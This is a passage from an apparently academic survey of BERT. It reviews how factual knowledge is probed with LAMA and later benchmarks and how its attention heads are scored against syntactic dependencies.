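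The facts come from four sources. Google-RE supplies birthplaces, birth dates and places of death from Wikipedia. T-REx, the largest set, supplies up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations from the database Wikidata, matched to Wikipedia sentences that express them. ConceptNet supplies common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly". SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, supplies 305 questions, which Petroni and colleagues rewrote as statements with a gap.

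| Set | Facts | Most frequent answer | Extraction system | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| T-REx, all relations | 34,039 | 22.0% | 33.8% | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| T-REx, one-to-one (capitals) | 937 | 1.8% | 10.0% | 68.0% | 74.5% |
| T-REx, many-to-one (birthplace) | 20,006 | 23.9% | 33.8% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| T-REx, many-to-many (shared borders) | 13,096 | 22.0% | 36.7% | 24.7% | 24.3% |
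| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8% | – | 15.6% | 19.2% |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | – | 14.1% | 17.4% |

The "most frequent answer" column shows a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common object. The baseline scores 22.0% on T-REx, only about ten points below BERT-large. A good part of that gap comes from the two one-to-one relations, which link countries or regions with their capitals. Over the other 39 relations, BERT-large averages about 30% and the baseline about 23%.

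The extraction system was given sentences known to state the facts and generous help in matching names, yet BERT-large did almost as well on T-REx and better on Google-RE. Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models trained on more and more text might become an alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text. They also warned that BERT might have learned only which words tend to occur together, without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts.

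Precision at one is a strict measure. BERT-large got no credit for "dogs" where LAMA's answer was "dog", or for "Labour" where the answer was the Australian spelling "Labor". BERT-large's top ten words included the right object for about 60% of the T-REx facts.

Petroni and colleagues described their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. Some templates work better than others, so a different wording might retrieve facts that theirs missed. They compared this to a database that stores a fact as "works-for" and returns nothing to a user who searches for "is-working-for". The argument assumes that BERT knows the facts it gets right and may also know some that it gets wrong. Later work tested both assumptions.

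### Better prompts, and what they learn

Some of the hand-written templates in LAMA were badly worded. The citizenship template was "[X] is [MASK] citizen", and the expected answer was the name of a country, as in "Jens Evensen is Norway citizen". BERT-base filled this gap with "Danish" and scored 0% on the relation. It scored 41.5% with "[X] is a citizen of [MASK]". The religion template had a similar fault, as Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) noted in *How to Query Language Models?*. It ended in "the [MASK] religion", where the grammar requires "Islamic", but the expected answer was "Islam". Rewording it raised BERT-base's score from 0.6% to 59.8%. These cases support the lower-bound argument, because the low scores came from the grammar of the templates.

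Researchers then searched for good prompts automatically, a prompt being the text that surrounds the subject and the gap. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, compared three methods, all of which use extra Wikidata facts that are not in LAMA:

- LPAQA, by Jiang and colleagues (2020), collects candidate prompts from text and by paraphrasing, then keeps the ones that score best on the extra facts.
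- AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues (2020), puts a fixed number of tokens between the subject and the gap. It replaces them one at a time, using gradients to estimate which token would most raise the probability of the right answers. The results are rarely readable. One prompt for the position a person held is "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]".
- OptiPrompt, Zhong and colleagues' own method, drops the requirement that a prompt consist of words. It learns a few vectors and feeds them to BERT in place of word embeddings.

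OptiPrompt leaves BERT's weights alone and adjusts only those vectors, by gradient descent on

$$L(v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(o_i \mid s_i, v)$$

$v$ stands for the learned vectors, $N$ is the number of training facts for the relation, and $p(o_i \mid s_i, v)$ is the probability BERT gives to the right object of fact $i$ when the prompt contains its subject $s_i$. Using these vectors raised BERT-base's accuracy on the T-REx facts from 31.1% to 48.6%.

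These results don't necessarily show that BERT knows 50% more facts than Petroni and colleagues had found. Although the training facts are about other subjects, they can still reveal which answers are likely, because Wikidata is lopsided. The answer is "Antarctica" for 72% of the facts about continents and "French" for 60% of those about native languages. Subjects' names also contain clues. Zhong and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which made no use of BERT and only counted which words in a subject's name went with which answers. It got 24.6% of the LAMA facts right, and 62.0% of those about manufacturers, where it could learn to answer "Chevrolet" for the Chevrolet Impala.

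To test whether prompts pick up such patterns, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and trained OptiPrompt on the result. This network has not been trained on any text, so any correct answers must come from the facts used to train the prompts. It still got 19.9% right on a subset of LAMA, compared with 50.8% for the real BERT-base. Nearly all of its correct answers came from prompts that produce the relation's most common answer for many or all subjects.

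AutoPrompt scored 0% on a BERT with random weights, probably because its search for prompts is harder there. Its prompts can still favor one answer regardless of the subject. With the pretrained BERT, the prompt about explorers and voting produces "bishop" for every subject. Prompts in plain English can also favor one answer. When LPAQA changed "[X] has the position of [MASK]" to "[X] has the position of a [MASK]", the share of "bishop" answers rose from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people were bishops.

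Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts rather than subtracting the random network's score from BERT's. Subtraction would not give the number of facts BERT knows, since BERT may also know facts that are easy to guess. They counted a fact as easy if the naive Bayes classifier got it right, or if a BERT with random embeddings or fully random weights did so after training on the extra facts. They counted all other facts as hard.

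| BERT-base's score on | Hand-written | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy facts (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard facts (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All facts (34,039) | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

OptiPrompt is 34 points more accurate than hand-written prompts on the easy facts and 9 points more accurate on the hard ones. AutoPrompt gains only 2.4 points on the hard facts. BERT therefore holds some facts that the original templates missed, but much of the improvement comes from answers that the training data alone can supply. Some of the 9-point gain may also come from the training data, because Zhong and colleagues could not rule out that some hard facts are guessable in ways their three models missed. Probes have the same problem because they also learn from labelled examples, and the random-weight experiment draws on earlier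 work on probes.

### Names that give the answer away

The hand-written templates involve no training, so they cannot learn answers in this way, but BERT can still guess. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, looked at the native languages BERT-base gave for five French-speaking actors. It answered "French" for Jean Marais, "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Albanian" for Orane Demazis, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "English" for Annick Alane. The one correct answer was for the actor with the most typically French name, and the wrong answers also matched the sound of the names.

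Poerner and colleagues removed questions of this kind from LAMA with two filters. The first deleted a fact if the subject's name contained the answer, as "Apple Watch" contains the name of its maker. This removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second filter tested each part of a person's name separately. For Jean Marais, they gave BERT the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: [MASK]", then did the same with "Marais". If "French" was among the top three words for either name, they deleted the fact. They called the remaining questions LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

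Averaged over Google-RE and T-REx, BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% on the full set to 24.6% after the first filter and 23.0% after both. BERT-base fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT-base in which they replaced the subject's name with a vector learned from Wikipedia for that particular person or thing. This version cannot use the spelling of the name, and its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. This suggests that the larger drops did not occur simply because the remaining facts were more obscure.

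BERT may have learned Jean Marais's language as well as the origin of "Jean", so a helpful name does not prove that it was guessing. The filters remove questions on which a correct LAMA answer could reflect either knowledge of the fact or a guess from the name. BERT-large keeps about three quarters of its score after filtering.

### Prompts that suggest an answer

A prompt can also favour certain answers even when it names no subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured this by masking the subject as well as the answer. They gave BERT-large "[MASK] was born in [MASK]" and recorded the probabilities of possible answers in the second gap, which can depend only on the prompt's wording.

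Suppose that this gives "London" a probability of 0.10 and "Oslo" 0.005. Now put in the name of a little-known physicist from Oslo, and suppose that the Norwegian name makes Oslo ten times more probable relative to London. With $p_0$ for the probabilities without a subject and $s$ for the subject, the comparison becomes

$$\log\frac{p(\text{Oslo}\mid s)}{p(\text{London}\mid s)} = \log\frac{p_0(\text{Oslo})}{p_0(\text{London})} + \Delta(s) = \log 0.05 + \log 10 \approx -3.0 + 2.3 = -0.7$$

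London remains about twice as probable as Oslo, so BERT gets the physicist wrong even though the name pointed strongly in the right direction. It would get an equally obscure Londoner right with no help from the name at all. On a test full of Londoners, this counts as knowledge. (The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one that matters.)

Cao and colleagues compared how often BERT predicted each answer when the subject was present with the probability it gave that answer from the prompt alone. The two were close, with a correlation above 0.6 for more than half of the relations.

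They then built a dataset called WIKI-UNI with the same 41 relations as LAMA, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its facts on average in LAMA, but 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT's predictions stayed almost as concentrated, with its five most frequent answers making up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI. Its precision fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

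The fall in BERT's score probably overstates the effect of the prompt. LAMA's T-REx facts come with Wikipedia sentences that express them, but Cao and colleagues sampled the WIKI-UNI facts from Wikidata without requiring such sentences, so BERT may never have read many of them. BERT's 16.5% on WIKI-UNI is also far above 1.7%, the highest possible score for a model that gave one fixed answer per relation. BERT's answers therefore do depend on the subject, though often not enough to outweigh the prompt.

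Prompt searches may also find prompts that score well because they favour the test's common answers, even if they express the wrong relation. For the relation between people and the cities where they worked, BERT-large scored 11.0% with "[X] used to work in [MASK]" and 40.3% with "[X] was born in [MASK]", an LPAQA prompt with the wrong meaning. When the subject is left out, the birth prompt happens to produce cities in much the same proportions as LAMA's answers. Cao and colleagues compared the two distributions using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is lower when the match is closer. It was 19.1 for the work prompt and 2.2 for the birth prompt. Across hand-written, LPAQA and AutoPrompt prompts, a lower average divergence went with a higher score.

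Adding examples to the prompt also raises scores. BERT-large completes "Rodmarton is a [MASK]" with "farmer", although Rodmarton is an English village. When "Nantmor is a village" comes first, it gives "village" a probability of 75.5%. Adolphs and colleagues put ten such examples about similar subjects before each T-REx question, and BERT-large's score rose to 44.8%. They concluded that language models contain more knowledge than researchers had assumed, though the other group interpreted similar results differently.

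The Nantmor example, however, contains the answer. When Cao and colleagues excluded examples that contained the right answer, the score rose less, from 30.4% to 36.2%. They also ranked the right answer only against words of the same type, such as other cities. Its position improved in 33% of cases, stayed the same in 35% and worsened in 31%, which is close to what chance would give. The examples mostly helped BERT identify what type of word to supply. Adolphs and colleagues' results fit this, because the gains were largest for vague relations such as "is a". On Google-RE, where the type of answer is already clear, the same ten examples lowered the score from 10.5% to 7.0%.

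### Misleading words and frequent companions

If BERT has stored a fact firmly, an irrelevant word before the question should not change its answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested this by adding "Talk?" before "Birds can [MASK]". The added word raised the probability BERT-large gives "talk" from about 0.06 to 0.82 and lowered the probability of "fly" from about 0.61 to 0.08. They call such a word a misprime, after psychological experiments in which one stimulus affects the response to the next.

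One test put different misleading words before questions that BERT-large had already answered correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. On the many-to-one relations of T-REx, a random word ("Dinosaurs? Munich is located in [MASK]") lowered accuracy by 22 points. A right answer to another question about the same relation ("Somalia?") lowered it by 48 points. A wrong answer that BERT itself had ranked highly ("Prussia?") lowered it by 60 points, and by 41 even when twenty neutral sentences such as "Good to know." separated the word from the question. Accuracy fell by 99.5 points on the birthplaces in Google-RE but by only 30 on the relations about capitals, which suggests that BERT holds facts about capitals more firmly.

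The size of the effect depends on how the misleading text is added to the input. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) added a passage about a different subject with a different, plausible answer. BERT-large lost 12.4 points when they joined the passage directly to the question, but only 0.5 when they marked it as a separate segment, with [SEP] in between. They suspect that this is because next-sentence prediction trained BERT to detect whether two segments belong together. BERT's next-sentence classifier classified only 10% to 14% of these passages as matching the question, compared with about 90% of the passages that a search engine had found for it. So BERT can disregard misleading text if the input marks where that text ends, but there is no such marker when a single misleading word is put in front of the question.

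Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT matches the question to similar text rather than recalling a fact. In the simplest case, it might answer with the word that appears most often with the subject. Barack Obama appears most often with Chicago, so a model that ignored "was born in" would answer "Chicago". A correlation between BERT's answers and how often words appear together cannot show whether BERT does this, because words also appear together when a fact connects them. For example, Paris often appears with France partly because it is the capital.

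Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate factual knowledge from the effect of words often appearing together. They counted how often each pair of words shared a sentence in BERT's training sources. They then tested both true statements and altered ones such as "Paris is not the capital of [MASK]", where "France" often appears with "Paris" but is the wrong answer. For each subject, they compared the word that appeared with it most often with the next most frequent one, and adjusted for how often each pair occurred.

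Elazar and colleagues estimate that BERT-large is 19.8 percentage points more likely to predict an object if it is the one that appears most often with the subject in the training text. The increase is 9.3 points if the object is the most common one for a given wording, and 4.1 points if the exact sentence appears in the training text. They did not retrain BERT on altered text, so these estimates depend on an assumption they call untestable, that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the predictions. Even if the estimates are accurate, much of BERT's behaviour could have other causes.

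### Different answers to the same question

A person who knows where someone was born gives the same answer however the question is worded. To test whether BERT does the same, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote and collected ParaRel, a set of 328 prompts for 38 LAMA relations, an average of 8.6 per relation. Graduate students checked a sample of the prompts and judged 95.5% of them to be paraphrases of the originals.

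They measured consistency on the 31 relations that have one right answer per subject. For a relation with $n$ prompts, each fact gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of prompts, and the score is the percentage of pairs on which BERT gives the same answer, right or wrong. They also restricted BERT's answers to the objects that occur with the relation, which excluded "tv" when the prompt called for the name of a television network. This makes the task easier, but BERT-large still gave the same answer on only 61.1% of pairs, ranging from 92% for capitals to 44% for owners of companies and other things. For the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it answered Amsterdam when the prompt used "was born in", Madagascar for "is native to", and Luxembourg for "is a [MASK]-born person".

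In ParaRel, BERT-large gets 65.7% of these facts right with at least one prompt, 48.1% with LAMA's original prompt and 29.5% with every prompt. The first figure shows that a single prompt misses some facts, as the lower-bound argument holds, but each extra prompt also gives the model another chance to guess correctly. Requiring a correct answer to every prompt excludes facts that the model gets right only with certain wordings, but a baseline that always guesses the relation's most common object still scores 23.1% because its answer never changes.

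BERT-large was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than on the rest (48.1%), so some of the inconsistency comes from gaps in its factual knowledge. Elazar and colleagues reduced inconsistency a little by training BERT-base further to give similar probabilities for paraphrases of three relations. Its consistency on 25 other relations rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and its accuracy rose from 45.6% to 47.4%.

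### Negation

Ettinger gave BERT pairs of sentences such as "A robin is a [MASK]" and "A robin is not a [MASK]", and compared the probabilities it assigned to "bird" and "tree". BERT gave the higher probability to the word that made the sentence true in every affirmative sentence but in none of the negated ones. The test had only 72 sentences, counting each completion as a separate sentence.

Kassner and Schütze ran a larger version of this test by adding "not" or a similar word to LAMA statements, which gave them 42,867 negated sentences. A word that makes a statement true should make its negation false, so they expected the top words for the two to differ. BERT-large kept the same top word for 45% of the facts in the many-to-one relations of T-REx and 31% of the ConceptNet statements. For "Birds cannot [MASK]", it predicted "fly" with a probability of about 0.74, higher than for the same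 sentence without the negation.

They also compared how BERT ranked its whole vocabulary for the two sentences in each pair, and the correlation was mostly above 0.85. High correlations are largely expected, because most words fit neither sentence. But the correlation was usually lower between two affirmative sentences about different subjects, such as Einstein's birthplace and Newton's, so adding "not" usually changes BERT's ranking less than changing the subject does.

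Negation did change BERT's top word in more than half of the many-to-one facts, so it would go too far to say that BERT ignores it. For "Lexus is not owned by [MASK]", it proposed Ferrari, Fiat and BMW, all of which make the sentence true. Shivagunde and colleagues, who had enlarged Ettinger's role-reversal test, also expanded the set of negation sentences, such as those about robins, from 18 pairs to 750. They found BERT highly sensitive to negation and suggested that the small size of the original test had skewed the earlier result.

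Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text for BERT to learn from. To test this, they trained a BERT-base from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, built from 200 invented subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives. For 70% of the subjects, the corpus contained both kinds of sentence, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". For the other 30%, it contained only one kind, and the model had to infer the other. The model recalled 90% of the sentences it had trained on but completed only 20% of the new ones correctly.

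The model failed equally on the affirmative and negated test sentences, so the experiment shows that it could not infer either form from the other, not that it had a specific problem with negation. When Kassner and Schütze trained the model further to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. This shows that BERT's architecture can handle negation, but not that the published BERT does, because the task supplied labels that ordinary training on text does not.

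Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, object to the test sentences. Research on negation in language models had almost always treated "not" as an operation on truth values. Gubelmann and Handschuh start from how speakers use the word, which is usually to reject something that the context has made plausible. People rarely have a reason to write "A robin is not a tree", and without context nothing indicates which of countless true completions they would choose. Using tests based on this view, Gubelmann and Handschuh reached much more optimistic conclusions about how well such models understand negation.

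One of Kassner and Schütze's observations supports the objection. After "The capital of X is not", BERT's top words were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which people are more likely to write there than the name of a random city. BERT is trained to predict what people write, so truth matters only where it affects that. "Birds cannot fly" is still an error, because it is false as well as odd. But the isolated sentences measure a mixture of negation and plausibility, so the early failures are weak evidence that BERT has not learned what "not" means.

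### What later tests changed

Later tests moved away from using a single template with a gap that any word could fill. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) revised ParaRel and used it to test newer models. The revised version keeps only relations with a single right answer and limits a model's choices to the answers listed for each relation, so a model can no longer fail for answering "Norwegian" where the test expected "Norway".

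*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) replaces the gap with complete statements. Each fact has a set of statements, one true and the others false, and a model is correct if it gives the true one the highest likelihood. The main version has 7,731 facts and a larger one has 40,916. Using whole statements makes it possible to compare masked language models with models that predict the next word, and Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models across the two types. Answers can also be longer than one token, although scoring a split word with BERT brings back the distortions of the pseudo-log-likelihood.

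Listing the possible answers also raises the score a model can get by guessing. With ten statements per fact, random guessing would score 10%, whereas with LAMA's vocabulary of 21,000 tokens it scores almost nothing. Ranking statements does not by itself remove the bias that Cao and colleagues measured, because a statement ending in "London" benefits from that word's frequency, just as "London" does when it fills a gap. To keep this bias from raising scores, a test needs answers that occur equally often, as in WIKI-UNI.

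## What BERT's attention heads attend to

In attention analysis, researchers study BERT's internal workings rather than its predictions. They mostly look for heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The results are hard to interpret, in large part because researchers must choose which of BERT's many heads to report.

### Scoring a head on one relation

Researchers score a head by comparing its attention with a dependency parse. In the parse, every word except the root depends on another word, called its parent, and the relation between the two has a label. In "The guard lost the old keys to a cabinet", the parent of "keys" is "lost", and "keys" is its direct object. The parent of each "the" or "a" is the noun it introduces.

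Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, scored every head of BERT-base against parses of Wall Street Journal text. For each word, they took the other word that received the most weight and counted it as correct if it was the parent. The accuracy of a head on relation $r$ is then

$$\frac{\left|\{(i,j) \in E_r : j = \arg\max_{m \neq i} \alpha_{im}\}\right|}{|E_r|}$$

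where $E_r$ contains every pair of a word $i$ and its parent $j$ with that relation, and $\alpha_{im}$ is the head's attention weight from word $i$ to word $m$. They also scored each head in the opposite direction, from parent to dependent. The tokenizer had split about 8% of the words. For these, Clark and colleagues added up the weights going to the pieces and averaged the weights coming from them.

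Suppose a head gives these invented weights from "keys": 0.45 to "lost", 0.30 to [SEP], 0.08 to "guard", 0.05 to "old" and 0.12 to everything else. "Lost" has the highest weight, so the head correctly links this object to its verb.

The baseline always picks the word at a fixed distance, chosen to work best for each relation. For objects, this is two words to the left, which finds the verb in "lost the keys" but here picks "the". For determiners, it is the next word, which is right for "The guard" and "a cabinet" but wrong for "the old keys". The baseline gets none of the objects and two of the three determiners in this sentence.

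The object score counts only words that the parse marks as objects. A head could get a perfect score while also linking subjects and adverbs to the verb, so a high score does not show that the head distinguishes objects from other words.

### Objects, determiners and coreference

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, applied much the same method to BERT-large, but used a different annotation scheme and ignored the direction of the link. They added a second baseline, the best head of a BERT-large with random weights. The table gives the best head's accuracy for six relations that both studies cover.

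| Relation | BERT-base (Clark) | Fixed distance | BERT-large (Htut) | Fixed distance | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3% | 51.7% | 96.3% | 56.7% | 12.6% |
| Direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% | 86.4% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Auxiliary verb | 81.1% | 71.5% | 81.0% | 55.5% | 16.3% |
| Adjective | 75.6% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 11.1% |
| Subject | 58.5% | 45.5% | 60.7% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
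| Adverb | 48.8% | 40.2% | 62.6% | 57.6% | 11.8% |

The best heads for determiners and objects beat the fixed-distance baseline by about 40 points or more. The advantage is small for adjectives and adverbs, and it nearly disappears for noun compounds, where Clark and colleagues' best head scores 70.4% and the baseline 70.2%.

The attention heads that are best at finding subjects still miss about two in five, yet BERT usually gets subject-verb agreement right. This is consistent with Lasri and colleagues' finding that information passes from subject to verb indirectly.

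The same head is often best for several relations. Head 10 in layer 4 of BERT-base is the best for adjectives, noun compounds and two kinds of auxiliary verb, all of which usually come just before their parent. This head may link words to the end of a phrase rather than track any one of these relations.

Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, as "the guard" and "she" might. They took expressions with an earlier mention in the text and checked how often the main word of the expression attended most to the main word of an earlier mention. In head 4 of layer 5, this happened 65% of the time. Picking the nearest other mention scored 27%, picking the nearest one with the same main word scored 52%, and a simple rule-based system scored 69%. The head came closest to the rule-based system on phrases built around common nouns (58% against 60%),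 perhaps because it can match synonyms. Coreference links usually span more words than grammatical relations do, so the head is unlikely to be finding them just by attending a fixed distance back.

### Combining heads

No head of BERT-base does well on all relations together. The best one finds 34.5% of all parents, while always choosing the next word finds 26.3%. To measure what the heads contain jointly, Clark and colleagues trained a classifier on the weights of all 144. It gives the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$ as

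$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, \alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

where $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$, and the 288 numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$ are what the classifier learns. It found 61% of parents. In another version, the importance of each head depended on the two words, which the classifier received as GloVe embeddings (fixed word vectors that ignore context). For "the" and "cat", for example, it could rely on the determiner head. This version found 77%.

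A small network given the GloVe embeddings and the distance between the words, but nothing from BERT, scored 58%, so the classifier that used attention alone did only slightly better than one without BERT. The 77% score is much stronger evidence, especially since the same classifier scored only 30% when the attention weights came from a BERT with random layers. As with a probe, some of the score may come from what the classifier learned from its labelled examples.

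### Why whole trees do not come out

Linking each word to the one it attends to most does not always produce a tree. A head might link "keys" to "lost" and "lost" back to "keys", cutting both off from the rest of the sentence. Htut and colleagues therefore also computed each head's maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the highest total weight that connects all the words without a loop. Although this method was given the correct root of each sentence, the best heads of BERT-large were only slightly better than a right-branching tree, which chains neighbouring words together and did not use the root. Htut and colleagues concluded that BERT has specialist heads for some relations but no "generalist" head that parses whole sentences.

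The extraction method also affects comparisons between models. RoBERTa scored below BERT when Htut and colleagues took the most attended word, but above it when they extracted relations from spanning trees.

Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, confirmed that one head is not enough. A spanning tree built from the best single head of BERT-base found 37.2% of parents, against 35.5% for a right-branching tree, this time with the root given to both. Averaging up to four heads for each relation and direction, then building one tree from the results, raised the score to 52.0% and used 48 different heads. Using the same eight heads for every relation, four per direction, still scored 51.2%.

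Averaging helps because different heads handle different cases of the same relation. One head links an adjective to its noun when they are at most two positions apart, and another does so when they are further apart, as in "a stable, green economy". So even if no single head contains whole trees, that does not mean the weights lack this information, although 52% is still far from a good parse.

### Five recurring patterns

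In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues sorted attention maps, the grids of weights that one head produces for one input, into five patterns based on how they look rather than on grammar. They trained an image classifier on about 400 hand-labelled maps, and it reached an F1 score of 0.86 (1 is perfect). They then used it to estimate how common each pattern is in BERT-base after fine-tuning on various tasks.

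The share of heterogeneous maps, which fit none of the other patterns, ranged from 32% for a paraphrase task to 61% for a task on duplicate questions. Sun and Marasović repeated the analysis with the same classifier in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) and published figures for every pattern. The table gives their figures for three tasks.

| Pattern | What each position attends to | Paraphrase | Similarity | Sentiment |
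|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | The same few tokens, mainly [SEP] and [CLS] | 31.8% | 35.5% | 17.6% |
| Diagonal | The previous or next token | 10.2% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| Vertical and diagonal | A mixture of these | 14.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Block | All the tokens in its own sentence | 3.4% | 4.0% | 38.5% |
| Heterogeneous | Varies with the input | 39.8% | 50.4% | 37.8% |

The shares are rough estimates. On the paraphrase task, Kovaleva and colleagues found that 32% of maps were heterogeneous, while Sun and Marasović found 39.8%. The high figure for blocks in the sentiment task is also odd, because its inputs contain only one sentence, so a "block" there can only mean attention spread over the whole input.

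Kovaleva and colleagues expected linguistic information mainly in the heterogeneous maps, and treated the share of heads with such maps as an upper limit on the share that capture structure beyond neighbouring words and separators. Other heads can also be relevant to grammar. When they looked for heads that link verbs with subjects, or nouns with pronouns, the candidates had diagonal maps, since such words are often neighbours in English. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) found almost no correlation (0.015) between a head having a heterogeneous map and surviving when researchers prune heads from the model, so heterogeneous heads are not clearly more important to BERT.

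### Attention to [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation

The vertical pattern accounts for a large part of BERT's attention. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. Each passage had 128 tokens, two of them [SEP], so an even spread would give [SEP] about 1/64 of the attention. Heads in early layers attend heavily to [CLS], heads in middle layers to [SEP], and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. In some heads, over 90% of the attention from [SEP] tokens goes to the two [SEP] tokens.

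Other heads attend to tokens by position. Four heads give more than half of their weight to the previous token on average, and five to the next. Some heads in the first layer spread their attention so widely that no word gets more than about 10%.

Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to [SEP] when their usual function doesn't apply. In the object head, for example, words other than nouns attend mostly to [SEP]. Studies of grammar usually ignore tokens such as [SEP]. Clark and colleagues report that this makes little difference to the accuracy of most heads, but it can hide how strong a link is. If the object head gives 0.90 of the weight from "to" to [SEP], for example, its next largest weight might be only 0.03, to "lost". Once [SEP] is ignored, "lost" is counted as the link for "to", just as it was for "keys" with a weight of 0.45. This matters most for whole trees, which need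 a link for every word, even when almost all of a word's attention goes to [SEP].

Rogers and colleagues also argue that if [CLS] gathers information about the whole sentence, it may store some of the syntax, which the attention weights between words would not show. In their view, if attention to special tokens affects BERT's predictions, the weights between words alone don't justify conclusions.

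### Picking the best of hundreds of heads

Researchers who try 384 heads and report the best one will find some high scores by luck. In Htut and colleagues' random network, which gives a rough baseline for luck, the best head reached only 11% to 17% on the relations in the table above, so luck cannot explain an accuracy of 86% on objects.

Chance can affect scores for rare relations more. For clausal subjects, as in "What she said surprised him", the best random head scored 22.2%. Fine-tuning BERT-large on an inference task raised its best score from 48.1% to 63.0%. All the scores for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so the test probably had only 27 examples, and fine-tuning added four correct answers.

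A similar problem affects Kovaleva and colleagues' search for heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes, such as "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated". For each head, they averaged the largest weight between such words over 473 sentences. Two of the 144 heads stood out, averaging 0.201 and 0.209. Both were above the 99th percentile for all heads, but the top two of 144 values will always be above that percentile. A comparison with unrelated words at similar distances would be more informative. Kovaleva and colleagues themselves called the evidence limited.

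A better safeguard is to choose heads using one set of sentences and score them on another. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose heads using 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament and tested them on news and Wikipedia text. The best single heads still scored 95.2% on determiners and 84.9% on objects, close to the earlier results. For the more common relations, ten parsed sentences were enough to choose heads that beat the fixed-distance baseline.

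Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, still pick the best head on the sentences used for scoring, but their comparison makes this less of a problem. They trained small BERT models with 32 heads each on 1,000 to 60,000 passages, using five random seeds for each dataset size. Heads that find parents appeared only above a certain amount of data. Every model had the same number of heads to choose from, so picking the best one cannot by itself explain the difference.

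### Distance or grammar

An attention head that outperforms the fixed-distance baseline may still follow a simple rule. For example, a head that links each determiner to the next noun would connect "the" to "keys" in "the old keys" without parsing the phrase, but this would not show knowledge of syntax in a strong sense. The baseline is weak because it cannot use even parts of speech.

Languages with other word orders are a harder test of whether a head tracks syntax or only a fixed distance between words. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, scored a multilingual BERT on translations of the same sentences in 18 languages. In Hindi, the verb usually comes last, so other words often separate it from its subject. Always choosing the word at the best fixed distance identifies 39% of subject-verb links in English but only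 10% in Hindi. One head, the ninth in layer 3, identifies 60% in English and 52% in Hindi. A fixed distance therefore can't explain this head's accuracy, though a looser rule such as "the nearest verb" might.

Whole trees gave less consistent results. The best head beat a baseline that links neighbouring words by 11 points in English but by only one in French, Italian and Chinese. In Korean, Limisiewicz and colleagues, who combined heads of multilingual BERT, scored well below their baseline (28.8% against 49.3%), whereas Ravishankar and colleagues' best single head beat theirs (64% against 55%). Several differences between the studies could explain this. Ravishankar and colleagues ignored the direction of links and used the test sentences to choose the best head, while Limisiewicz and colleagues chose heads using a separate Korean collection, whose annotation may follow different conventions.

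### Pictures and averages

Papers on attention often include diagrams in which lines run neatly from objects to verbs. Clark and colleagues noted that their own diagrams show relations on which heads do particularly well. Rogers and colleagues warn that such examples are often hand-picked and are not definitive evidence.

The word labels on an attention map can also mislead, because after the first layer the vector at "keys" already contains information from other words. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traced each head's output back to the original input tokens. The vertical and diagonal stripes faded, but the blocks remained visible up to layer 4.

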